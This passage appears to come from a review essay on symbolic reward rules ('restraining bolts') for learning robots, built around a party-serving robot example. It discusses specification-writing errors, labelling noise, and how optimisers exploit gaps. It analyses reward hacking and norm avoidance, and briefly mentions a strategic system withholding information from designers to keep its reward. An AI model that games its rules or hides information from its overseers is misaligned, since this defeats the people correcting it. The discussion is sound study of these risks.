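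One task was to write a formula for "red is on exactly once", which has the same form as the host's rule about drinks. In the language of the party, a common wrong answer was

◇(drink₁ ∧ ○□¬drink₁)

One plausible but wrong formula means that guest 1 receives a drink at some step and none after that. It is true even of a guest who has had six drinks, since one of them must have been the last. A bolt with this formula would withhold its reward for only one step each time the robot served a surplus drink. Eight wrong answers of this kind came from the symposium, apparently from four people who each made the same mistake in both logics. Only about ten attendees are likely to have seen this task, since the survey gave each attendee two of the five writing tasks.

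Tools can catch some errors of this sort. The formula □(red → ○(¬red ∧ ○red)) requires each red light to be followed by another one two steps later, so no finite trace that contains a red light can satisfy it. A few participants missed this and thought that a trace only had to be long enough. An auditor who added ◇red and ran the consistency check would see the contradiction. The check would not catch the faulty drinks formula, because many evenings satisfy it.

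An auditor has to both read a formula and judge whether it is good enough for its purpose. Siu and colleagues tested this judgment in 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. They used signal temporal logic, which adds numerical quantities and time limits to LTL. In each case, participants saw the starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. They then decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

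The participants answered correctly 45 per cent of the time on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants also tended to approve specifications, including invalid ones. They usually judged valid specifications correctly, but more often than not they also approved those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor who did the same would approve rules that permit the behaviour they were meant to exclude. Participants more familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate (rank correlation 0.28), but the 13 who knew the field best were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

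Neither set of studies copies a real audit. Siu and colleagues gave people an unfamiliar task with little at stake, and do not claim their figures carry over to the validation of real robots. Greenman and colleagues note that engineers would normally have verification tools. But real specifications are likely to be longer than those in the studies, and an auditor may have to judge dozens at once.

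### Judging examples instead of formulas

An advocate of symbolic rules could answer that people needn't work with the formulas themselves. Because a formula has an exact meaning, a program can translate it into English, or generate example evenings that satisfy it and others that break it, and the host can check those instead.

The evidence that translating specifications into English helps people check them is weak. Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ detectably between the three formats. English is also ambiguous. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. Most readers would expect the motor to stop there, but the logical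 "until" allows it to keep running. Language models can translate English into logic, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that they make errors and that people have to supervise the results closely.

Checking concrete examples looks more promising. In all five groups in the table, people made the fewest mistakes when they only had to match a formula to a trace. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool built on this idea. The user describes a rule in words, and a language model proposes several formal versions of it. PICK then finds cases on which the versions disagree, and the user accepts or rejects each one. PICK discards a version once it conflicts with two of the user's judgements. For example, the correct drinks rule and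 the faulty one above disagree about an evening on which guest 1 gets two drinks, and the host only needs to know whether such an evening is acceptable.

The most detailed results are for regular expressions, which are formal patterns that describe text, such as the valid ways to write a time. One group of 50 people chose from a list of candidate patterns. Two other groups of 50 used PICK to judge examples, one with the list in view and one without it. The table shows the share of people in each group who reached the right result.

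| Problem | Choosing from a list | PICK, list visible | PICK, list hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words made of the letters a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The differences between PICK and the plain list were statistically significant for words and dates, and for times when the list was hidden. In the dates problem, none of the candidates was correct, so the right response was to reject them all. Only about a quarter of the people who inspected the patterns did this, compared with about two-thirds of those who judged examples. An auditor may well be in the same position, with several plausible drafts of a rule that are all wrong.

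Prasad and colleagues also tried the tool on LTL with people who had almost no knowledge of it. After judging a median of 8 to 13 traces, depending on the number of candidate formulas, these novices matched the trained participants in the earlier studies of misconceptions. This is impressive because they did it without having to read a formula, but the benchmark is modest, since the trained participants made many mistakes.

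Software could also search for the rule without any drafts. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that lists all LTLf formulas up to a certain size, asks a teacher to label traces as acceptable or unacceptable, and discards every formula that conflicts with a label. It identified all 36 target formulas, from as many as 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when it could ask about any sequence of events, and 2.5 when it asked only about sequences that a simulated environment could produce. In the second case, the program guarantees that the result matches the intended rule only in that environment. If the host's simulator never moved the guests, two formulas could give the same result on every simulated evening but different results on an evening when guests swapped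 seats.

The teacher in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake. A person who misjudged one trace in fifty would make at least one mistake in 16 labels about 28 per cent of the time, and a single wrong label eliminates the correct formula. Prasad and colleagues found a similar problem with real people. In early trials, PICK dropped a candidate after one unfavourable judgement, and many participants ended up with no candidates at all. Raising the threshold to two unfavourable judgements made this noticeably less common.

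The examples can contain only the fluents the host has already chosen, so the host cannot use them to find cases those fluents do not cover, such as an adult's beer set down beside a child.

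## What does a hand-written vocabulary leave out?

Even if every formula means exactly what the host intended, the party can go wrong in at least three ways.

A robot has to follow its host's rule that each guest gets exactly one snack. The vocabulary has no fluent for allergies, so the robot follows the rule and still brings biscuits that make a guest with a nut allergy ill.

Later, a tall sixteen-year-old asks for a beer, the face classifier labels him an adult, and the robot serves him. This time the host has the right fluent, minor₂, but the labelling function gives it the wrong value.

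Then the robot puts an open bottle of wine on a table where a child is sitting, and rolls away. Even someone who watched the whole scene could not be sure whether the robot has served the child. The fluent alcohol₁ exists and the camera captured everything, but the host never decided what counts as receiving a drink.

A perfect camera would have prevented the mistake about age, but it would not have prompted the host to ask about allergies or resolved the question about the bottle.

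Once the host thinks of allergies, the rule itself costs little:

□(nutAllergy₁ → ¬nuts₁)

If nuts₁ means "guest 1 is receiving nuts", this rule has the same form as the rule about alcohol. Its automaton also has two states, and the host could add many other allergens under the same "always" without needing a third state. The hard parts are realising that the fluent is necessary and finding out, for each guest and each dish, whether it is true.

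### Open texture

The bottle is an example of what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the open texture of rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart gives two reasons why lawmakers cannot remove all such doubts in advance. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aim is partly undecided. They wanted a quiet park and were thinking of cars, but they never considered whether to give up some quiet so that children could play with toys. When the case comes up, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the aim more definite.

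The host is in the same position. The rule about alcohol could be there to keep children from drinking, or to keep the robot from handing them drinks. The host does not need to decide which until somebody leaves a bottle within a child's reach. Until that decision is made, there is no correct label for the classifier to learn, and more training data would help only if the people who labelled it had already made the choice.

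A bolt can't leave the question open, because every fluent is either true or false at every step. Suppose one programmer makes drink₁ true when guest 1's hand closes around something the robot has carried. Then the robot breaks no rule by leaving the bottle, but it does break one if the child picks the bottle up. Another programmer makes drink₁ true when the robot lets go of a drink within half a metre of guest 1. Then the robot breaks the rule as soon as it puts the bottle down, or if it sets an adult's beer too close to the child. The host's formula is the same in both cases. The programmer has made the choice that Hart leaves to a judge, perhaps without noticing, and an auditor who reads only the formula will not find it.

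### How people complete a contract

Economists have a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every possible situation, and hardly anybody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the economic work on incomplete contracts to the reward functions of artificial agents. It does not discuss bolts, but a bolt adds to a reward function, and most of the paper's reasons why contracts are incomplete also apply to the party. The host may not have thought of allergies, or may have decided that a rule was not worth the trouble for ten guests. Or a guest may have an allergy and have told nobody, so no sensor could supply the label.

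Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot whose reward depends only on how many boxes it carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid per box, under a contract that also doesn't mention vases, would walk around it. They argue that the difference comes from what surrounds the contract. Courts read unwritten terms into agreements, employers dismiss careless workers, neighbours criticise them, and most people feel guilty about breaking things. The worker can predict these reactions and treats them as part of the agreement.

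Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing the missing terms into the reward is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right answer depends so much on circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, the worker should probably let the vase break, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients.

They also warn that adding terms can do harm. When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a host who added a large bonus for serving everybody within half an hour would give the robot a reason to rush. If no fluent tracks whether drinks are spilled, the bonus might make the party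 worse.

### Who could fill the gaps for a bolt?

Among people, institutions decide new cases, and workers can guess the decisions beforehand. A bolt has no equivalent of either, since its automaton uses whatever values the labelling function supplies and the robot learns only from the rewards it received in training. If the host decides after the party that leaving a bottle counts as serving, the robot will keep leaving bottles until somebody retrains it.

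The host could act as the judge during the party. The labelling function would need an extra fluent, doubtful₁, which is true when the situation is unlike the ones the host has already ruled on. A mask could then remove "serve" until the host has answered. This would handle the bottle if the labelling function recognised the case as doubtful. It would not handle the biscuits, because a system that doesn't represent allergies would treat serving them as ordinary. The host would also have to keep answering questions, which becomes impractical with many robots or with decisions that take a fraction of a second.

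*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis by Benoît Alcaraz, describes a symbolic program that does part of the judge's work. The program weighs arguments on behalf of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, to decide whether a norm applies in the current context. The learning agent receives the decision as guidance. This process resembles a court more than a fixed formula does, because one consideration can defeat another. But the program builds its arguments from facts about the current state, and it can't use a fact for which it has no label.

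Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield favour agents that learn to predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. They leave open whether robots will also need specialised legal institutions. In the party example, their proposal would put the judgement inside the robot, whereas De Giacomo wanted a bolt that did not depend on the robot's internals. The host could keep the judgement outside by having a separate system make the prediction and pass it to the bolt as a fluent, but the restraint would then be only as reliable as that system's predictions.

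### Learning the rules from examples

Several groups have tried to ease the authority's work by learning the rules from data. In the 2020 imitation study by De Giacomo and colleagues, a program built the bolt's automaton from good and bad runs, but no person judged those runs. According to *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, the researchers first chose a formula, then marked each run by whether it satisfied that formula. The experiments therefore show that the program can recover a rule expressible in the given fluents, but they don't test what happens when the judge cares about something those fluents can't express.

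In that case no automaton can succeed. Suppose the robot serves biscuits to guest 1 on two evenings that produce identical traces. Guest 1 has a nut allergy on one of the evenings, and the host marks that evening as bad and the other as good. An automaton gives identical traces the same verdict, so it must get one of the evenings wrong. If the labels are accurate and the host judges consistently, such a contradiction proves that a fluent is missing. A host who collected these pairs would know where to look for missing fluents.

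Real labels are not always accurate, and a program that tolerates bad labels may discard this evidence. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a program that learns reward machines, which are close relatives of bolts, from unreliable sensors. Prob-IRM searches for a small machine that fits most of the examples, with a penalty for each example it ignores. Rare examples may get small penalties, so the program could lose valid but unusual behaviour, as Parac and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, one evening with a sick guest among hundreds of good evenings would look much like a sensor error. To counter this, they also generate examples from the machine learned so far, which preserves behaviour already learned but cannot add behaviour the machine never included.

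Learned rules can also omit conditions that happened to hold throughout the data. Parac and colleagues describe a robot that must bring coffee to an office, in a building where the only route there passes the coffee machine. Their program would learn the rule "go to the office", since every successful run fits it. If somebody later opened another door, a robot that arrived without coffee would still satisfy the rule.

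The Pinocchio thesis applies rule learning to exceptions. Its method needs explicit norms, which people often have to write by hand, and Alcaraz considers it even harder to list the circumstances that suspend a norm or bring it back into force. His program extracts these circumstances from recorded decisions and builds them from attribute-value pairs, with continuous attributes divided into intervals. It could discover that a curfew doesn't apply to guests over a certain age, but only if age was among the recorded attributes. The host still has to choose the vocabulary, even though the program finds the exceptions.

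### What happens when the labels are wrong

In their Pac-Man study, Neufeld and colleagues defend assuming a ready-made labelling function because it separates learning the norms from recognising what is in an image. This separation is convenient for research, but labelling errors affect temporal rules in ways that a classifier's accuracy does not reflect.

Even an accurate detector gives many false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of a 108-square map with coffee on two of the squares and a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time. When the detector reports coffee, there is only a 65 per cent chance that coffee is there, because the robot spends so much more time on squares without it. The host's classifier would do worse. If one guest in a hundred is a minor and the classifier classifies 99 per cent of both adults and minors correctly,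 then among 10,000 guests it flags 99 minors and 99 adults, so half of its alarms are false.

An automaton then stores the error in its state. Suppose a robot that cannot see the flags serves one beer each to 100 adults, and one formula covers all the guests. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the probability that it flags none of the adults is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. On the remaining 63 per cent of such evenings, the bolt registers a violation that did not happen. The original bolt would then withhold the reward for the rest of the evening, so the robot would have no incentive to obey the rule for the remaining guests.

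One improvement is to keep probabilities instead of firm labels, as Prob-IRM does. It gives the learner a probability for each state of the machine. Parac and colleagues tested it on errands in a grid-world office and on a game with moving coloured balls, usually with one unreliable sensor. At 90 per cent confidence, agents using the learned machines performed about as well as agents using hand-written ones. At 80 per cent, performance fell on the hardest office task, mainly because of one difficult set of maps. An older method that ignored the noise did well on most tasks when the labels were perfect, but much worse when they were unreliable.

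"Confidence" in these tests means the probability that a reported event happened. By the paper's formula, a detector on the coffee map needs to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time to reach 80 per cent confidence. The sensors' accuracy was therefore much higher than their confidence percentages.

Even so, the method failed on longer tasks. At 80 per cent confidence, agents learned to visit two or three places in order, but they did worse with four and drastically worse with five, because runs without a labelling error become exponentially rarer as the sequence grows. If each detection is right with probability 0.8, all five are right only about a third of the time.

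In another test, Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial sensors with simple trained classifiers, which is closer to how a host would obtain labels. The classifiers' average F1 scores ranged from 0.95 for mail to 0.59 for the squares the robot had to avoid. F1 combines missed and false detections, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Agents with a learned machine ended only slightly behind agents with the correct, hand-written one, but poor labels kept both below the best possible level.

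### Looking twice at the same thing

Using probabilities can also make a robot overconfident if it counts repeated observations of the same thing as independent evidence. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that must bring gold to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from fool's gold. Suppose it believes that a certain square contains gold with probability 0.3. If it treats every dig there as fresh evidence, its belief that it has found gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and approaches certainty after many. Digging there again shouldn't change its belief, because the square either contains gold or it doesn't.

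Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking a reward machine's state when labels are uncertain:

| Method | How the agent treats labels | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | accepts the most likely label as true | often dug up fool's gold and left; often reversed through a red light |
| Independent updating | counts each reading as new evidence | dug at one square repeatedly; often stayed outside a kitchen, increasingly sure that it was clean |
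| Temporal dependency modelling | uses a model of the whole history to estimate the machine's state | came close to an agent with perfect labels in all four test worlds |

The car in the traffic test had only a forward-facing camera, so it could not see the light when it reversed into the junction. With the naive method, it then could not represent the possibility that the light had been red.

The success of temporal dependency modelling shows that an agent can follow temporal rules well without perfect perception. Outside the toy mining problem, however, the model was a neural network that needed a lot of labelled data. Li and colleagues trained it on 2,000 runs per world in which they knew the machine's true state at every step. Each model works for only one reward machine, so a new rule requires a new model. They also warn that some transitions may be too rare in practice for the model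 to learn, and rule violations by a well-behaved robot would be among them.

The result also assumes that the rewards in training come from the true labels, which may not hold for a bolt. In the work of Li and colleagues, only the agent's perception is unreliable, so the car that reversed through a red light did lose points for it. A bolt's labelling function determines the reward itself, so if the host's camera misjudges a guest's age during training, tracking the automaton's state more carefully cannot correct the reward. Parac and colleagues similarly assume that the agent always learns for certain when a task has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance from a human supervisor.

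A host who trains the robot in simulation can meet this condition, because the simulator stores every simulated guest's age. The robot could learn from true labels and work with uncertain ones at the party. But the simulator contains only the facts somebody programmed into it, so this helps with errors about age but not with forgotten allergies.

### A transparent rule over an opaque label

Large pretrained models can label things for which nobody has built a sensor. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model released in 2024, pictures of the traffic world and written descriptions of the fluents. With no special training, it was nearly as effective as a classifier they had trained for the purpose. The test used recorded runs in a simple drawn world, but it means that a host might add a fluent by writing a sentence. For the nut allergy, "the dish contains nuts" may be enough.

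A host who worries about forgotten cases could write a broader rule, □¬harm₁, where the fluent harm₁ means "something harmful is happening to guest 1". This covers the allergy, the beer, the bottle and much that the host never imagined. Anybody can read the formula, it will pass the consistency check, and a log will record exactly when the model classified something as harmful. But the formula doesn't specify what counts as harm, so everything the host wants to know about the robot's restraint is now inside the model.

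An opaque classifier is tolerable if people can check its labels against independent evidence and somebody measures its errors. The host can compare minor₁ with a birth certificate and nuts₁ with a recipe. But for harm₁ the only standard is human judgement, and people disagree about the bottle. Testing the model on clear cases would give a reassuring error rate that has little bearing on the unclear ones.

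The host could break the broad fluent into narrower ones, such as "an open bottle is within guest 1's reach" and "guest 1 is drinking". Each is checkable, and an auditor can see the host's choice about bottles in the rule that connects them. This seems the best use of a learned labeller, because the network recognises bottles and the formula determines what follows from their presence. But the host has to know which narrow fluents to ask for, so this approach loses the coverage that made the broad fluent attractive.

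A program could in principle find the fluents as well, but Prob-IRM receives a fixed list of propositions. Parac and colleagues leave learning the labelling function alongside the machine to future work, and note that others have begun to learn labelling functions through interaction with an environment. If a program did propose its own fluents, the authority would have to work out what each one meant before approving a rule that used it. A fluent that perfectly separates the good evenings from the bad ones might correspond to "contains nuts", or to the colour of the plate on which the caterer happened to serve the nut biscuits.

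### Amending the rules after something has gone wrong

Lawyers and economists don't regard every incomplete contract as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that parties may deliberately leave terms open until they know more, then renegotiate or let a third party decide. An authority could do the same with its bolt, starting with a short vocabulary and adding to it after each incident.

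The first problem is that the host learns about the allergy because a guest falls ill, which may be acceptable for an upset stomach but not for anaphylactic shock. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the underlying choice as one between releasing a system early and waiting for better information about its reward.

Amending a bolt also takes more work than amending a statute. Adding a two-state rule doubles the number of combinations of automaton states, and the robot has no experience of the new half. Ordered bolts can suspend an existing norm by reweighting what the agent has already learned, but they can't add a norm with a new fluent this way, because the agent hasn't learned anything about it yet. If the host adds a formula to a mask, it takes effect at once, though the robot may then have to learn new ways to do its job.

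The host should keep the raw video as well as the log of fluents. The log uses only the old vocabulary, so without the video nobody can apply a new fluent to past evenings to find out how often the robot served nuts to allergic guests without anyone noticing.

Letting a program make the amendments removes some of the work, but the program can keep switching between incomplete answers. Parac and colleagues construct a task that an agent can complete by visiting either of two places, A or B. The learner incurs a smaller penalty by ignoring the rarer kind of success than by adding a second path to the machine. As runs accumulate, it switches between "visit A" and "visit B" and never learns "visit either". The number of runs needed for each switch grows exponentially, so Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice.

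All of this assumes the agent doesn't interfere with the amendment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that a sufficiently strategic system would withhold information from its designers to keep its original reward.

### The case for narrow domains

Defenders of symbolic restraints can reply that most of these difficulties come from expecting the vocabulary to cover too much. A rule about alcohol and minors doesn't have to anticipate everything that might happen at a party. Hart himself thought that rules guide most conduct without fresh judgement, because most cases fall clearly inside or outside them, as when a driver sees a red light.

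Many trades already have an agreed vocabulary. European Union food law, for example, names 14 groups of allergens that caterers must declare, including nuts, milk and shellfish. A host who adopted that list would have fluents with agreed meanings and suppliers who are obliged to provide the labels. The list omits less common allergies, such as kiwi fruit, but anyone can see what is missing, which isn't true of a network's representation of harm.

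An authority can also change the environment to suit the vocabulary. Suppose the host bans bottles and lets the robot serve only single cups, placed in a guest's hand. The programmers' two definitions of "receiving a drink" then agree in nearly every case. Factories do something similar when they fence off robots and mark the floor. "Serve" still has an open texture, but the robot no longer encounters the cases where the word's meaning is unclear.

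This is a good answer for a serving robot, and probably for many other useful machines. It works because it limits both what the agent can do and what the rule is about. The meaning of "serve" stays clear because the robot has only one way of serving. An agent that could also order deliveries, unlock the drinks cabinet or ask an older guest to pass a glass along would raise new questions about the same fluent, even though the host's rule would still cover only alcohol and minors. People want highly capable agents largely for this breadth of action, so an authority cannot keep such an agent's domain narrow just by writing rules about a narrow subject.

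## Do capable learners exploit what the vocabulary leaves out?

The host has no fluent for setting fire to the curtains, but the serving robot will almost certainly not burn them, because doing so brings it no reward. The nut biscuits did harm by accident, since the robot gained nothing from the guest's allergy. Optimisation pressure adds a different danger, because it leads a learner towards gaps in the vocabulary that it can exploit for reward.

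### Why a larger reward does not help

A bolt lowers the value of behaviour that its formulas reject. The learner then takes the best of what remains, which includes both behaviour the host would accept and gaps. Let T(π) be the reward that a policy π earns from the robot's task, and let B be what the bolt pays a policy that keeps every rule. If a is the best acceptable policy and g the best policy that uses a gap, the robot prefers the gap exactly when

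T(g) + B > T(a) + B

B appears on both sides, so only the task rewards matter. (This assumes that both policies collect B equally often, which fails if the agent can procrastinate.)

The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from any of the studies. Guest 1 is a minor. The robot's designer wasn't thinking about children and set the reward at 10 points for handing a guest a beer and 6 for a coke. Leaving a beer on the table within the guest's reach earns 9, because the guest will usually pick it up, and asking an older guest to pass one along earns 8. The host's bolt adds 10 points if the robot follows the rule about alcohol.

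| Behaviour | Task reward | Total with the original rule | Total after one new fluent | Total after two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand the child a beer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave a beer within reach | 9 | **19** | 9 | 9 |
| Ask an older guest to pass it | 8 | 18 | **18** | 8 |
| Serve coke | 6 | 16 | 16 | **16** |

Under the original rule, the robot leaves the beer within reach. Raising the bolt's reward to 1,000 brings the totals to 1,006 for coke and 1,009 for the beer on the table, so the robot still leaves the beer. The log stays empty in both cases. Masking the action of handing over a beer does no better, because the robot then chooses between 9 points for the beer on the table and 6 for coke.

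Suppose the host finds out and adds a fluent for alcohol within guest 1's reach. The robot now asks an older guest to pass the beer. It serves coke only after the host adds a second fluent. The host only needs to close gaps that earn the robot more than the best acceptable behaviour, but may not know which those are until the robot finds them. A fluent with a threshold may need several repairs. If "within reach" means within one metre, the robot can put the glass down slightly further away, provided this still earns more than 6.

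Whether the robot discovers a gap depends partly on how it searches. If using a gap takes six particular moves in a row and the robot picks each move at random from five actions, it will find the sequence about once in 15,625 attempts. A robot that plans with a model of the room may find the same sequence without random trial and error.

### Why the next exploit resembles the last

According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, if programmers penalise the behaviour that an agent's criterion ranks highest, the next-best option may be a very similar behaviour that avoids the penalty. The reason given in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* is that a behaviour somebody had to ban probably scored highly, and similar behaviours will often score highly too.

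The word "nearest" is slightly misleading, because a learner looks for a high score, not similarity. Handing a guest a beer and leaving it on the table are similar because both get beer to the guest, which the designer rewards. The host can therefore start looking for further gaps by considering other ways to produce whatever made the banned behaviour score well.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a similar cycle in the training of language models, in which the model exploits an evaluator, people repair the evaluator, and further optimisation responds to the repair. The paper also cautions that an incomplete score need not lead to exploitation, since a score can leave out a great deal and still rank the options for a particular task correctly. The danger comes from combining an incomplete or mistaken score with an optimiser that can exploit it.

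A well-known theorem can seem to contradict this, but an exploit can exist without a learner ending up using it. If the proxy, the reward an agent actually trains on, misranks two policies that both score below serving coke, the mistake has no effect on the best policy. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports that the theorem, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, proves that a proxy is unhackable if and only if it or the true reward is constant. That summary needs at least one exception, because a proxy identical to the true reward isn't hackable either.

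### What happens to the things nobody mentions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result about omissions. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective mentions only some of them. The model has these assumptions:

- The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the world reaches the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
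- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's proxy objective is continuous, rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
- The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go, or rises without limit.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unmentioned attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so the process would not have finished.

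Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system optimises only the first two. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four values to add up to at most 100. Suppose, for illustration, that the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and that none can fall below zero. If revenue and engagement rise together at the expense of the other two, the total climbs from 16 to 20, when all four values are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are both 7.1 and diversity and well-being are zero. The designers end up worse off than they started, though they would have been better off if the system had stopped when all four values were 5.

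Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Then, for any u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy with any algorithm eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness the guarantee fails, because the robot can keep raising some proxies while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

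### Does the theorem carry over to bolts?

It does not apply directly, because a bolt's reward does not rise continuously with anything. Once the agent has satisfied a formula, it cannot satisfy it any further. The pressure comes from the task reward, which usually rises with every extra delivery, and the bolt sets limits that the agent has to respect.

In the recommendation example, a bolt could require diversity or well-being to stay at 4 or above. If its rewards are large enough to enforce these limits, the system settles at the following values:

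| Rules | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Well-being at least 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 4 | 17.0 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Best possible for the designers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Two crude rules prevent nearly all of the loss, even if the designers don't know exactly how much they value each attribute. With only one rule, the attribute it names stops at the permitted minimum, but the other still falls to zero, as in Theorem 1. Bolts can therefore prevent most of the loss in this model, but only for attributes in the vocabulary.

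The theorem also assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, which is often false at a party. A biscuit without nuts takes no longer to serve than one with nuts, so a robot rewarded for each delivery has no reason to prefer either. It may still harm an allergic guest by chance, but better optimisation won't make this more likely. Driving carefully around children does take more time, so the robot will tend to drive less carefully if neither the task reward nor the bolt covers such care.

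The party has a fixed length and a finite stock of drinks, which also limits how far utility can fall. But the worst a tireless robot could do within those limits is bad enough for the host to want to avoid it.

### Triggering the exceptions

An agent can also exploit the rules even when no fluent is missing. Suppose the host allows a second drink if a guest's first one spills. A robot that earns points for each delivery could learn to serve drinks in glasses that tip over easily. The host has a fluent for spilled drinks and a formula for the exception, and both work as written.

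*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz's March 2026 thesis, calls this norm avoidance. It gives the human example of people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners could go outside. It also describes a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram waits at a stop to collect more passengers, which earns it more reward, and then speeds to make up the time.

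In the thesis's terms, an exception "defeats" a norm, and an agent avoids the norm if it then departs from it without one of two excuses. The first is that something outside the agent triggered the exception and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. The second is that the agent triggered the exception while following a fully compliant path to a goal, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

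As printed, the definition counts behaviour as avoidance if either of these conditions fails. Driving on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the whole road would then count as avoidance, since the car did not trigger the exception itself. Yet Alcaraz treats this as correct behaviour in his tests, so he presumably means that both conditions must fail.

His remedy gives the agent separate estimates of future violations, defeated norms and departures from norms. An agent is responsible for a defeat if it could have chosen an action that made the defeat less likely. The simplest version, Lex, first minimises violations, then departures from norms that the agent itself defeated, and only then maximises reward. Lex-C also considers whether the agent reaches its goals and how well it complies overall before reward. Lex-O also exempts an agent that triggered an exception while pursuing another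 goal by compliant means.

Alcaraz tested these methods on six small deterministic worlds. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of them, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. This is encouraging, but he built the worlds from the same distinctions that the methods use, and each has only a few states. The correct answer is also debatable in the case that separates Lex-C from Lex-O. In that case, an agent in an electricity network leaves some shared energy for its neighbours, then buys more from the national grid under an exception that leaving the energy triggered. Alcaraz accepts the purchase but suggests Lex-C for anyone who disagrees.

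The remedy does not address the case of the beer on the table. The host's rule has no exception for the robot to trigger, and the labels show no departure from the rule, so all of the new estimates are zero. The remedy also does not cover two robots that trigger exceptions for each other, which Alcaraz leaves for later research.

### Do larger networks make it worse?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They wrote nine such rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, insulin for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, then scored them by the intended reward. Depending on the environment, the largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

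In one traffic test, the true aim was a short average commute, but the agent's reward was the average speed of the cars. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car was not moving its passengers towards their destination.

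The nine rewards contained three kinds of error:

| Error in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Behaviour changed suddenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right concerns, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different concerns used for the same aim | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measurement over too narrow an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Missing fluents resemble the second and third kinds more than the first. Those two kinds had the worse record, although nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rate. The sudden changes matter to an authority that plans to watch for trouble and amend its rules. Pan and colleagues tried several programs for detecting aberrant policies, and each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

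Changes other than larger networks also lowered the true reward. In the traffic environment, finer control of acceleration lowered it while the agent's own reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic environment, more testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly. The agent's reward ignored the political cost of restrictions, so better information helped it pursue an incomplete aim. In the earlier bar example, better perception helped the robot obey because the rule covered what mattered to the host.

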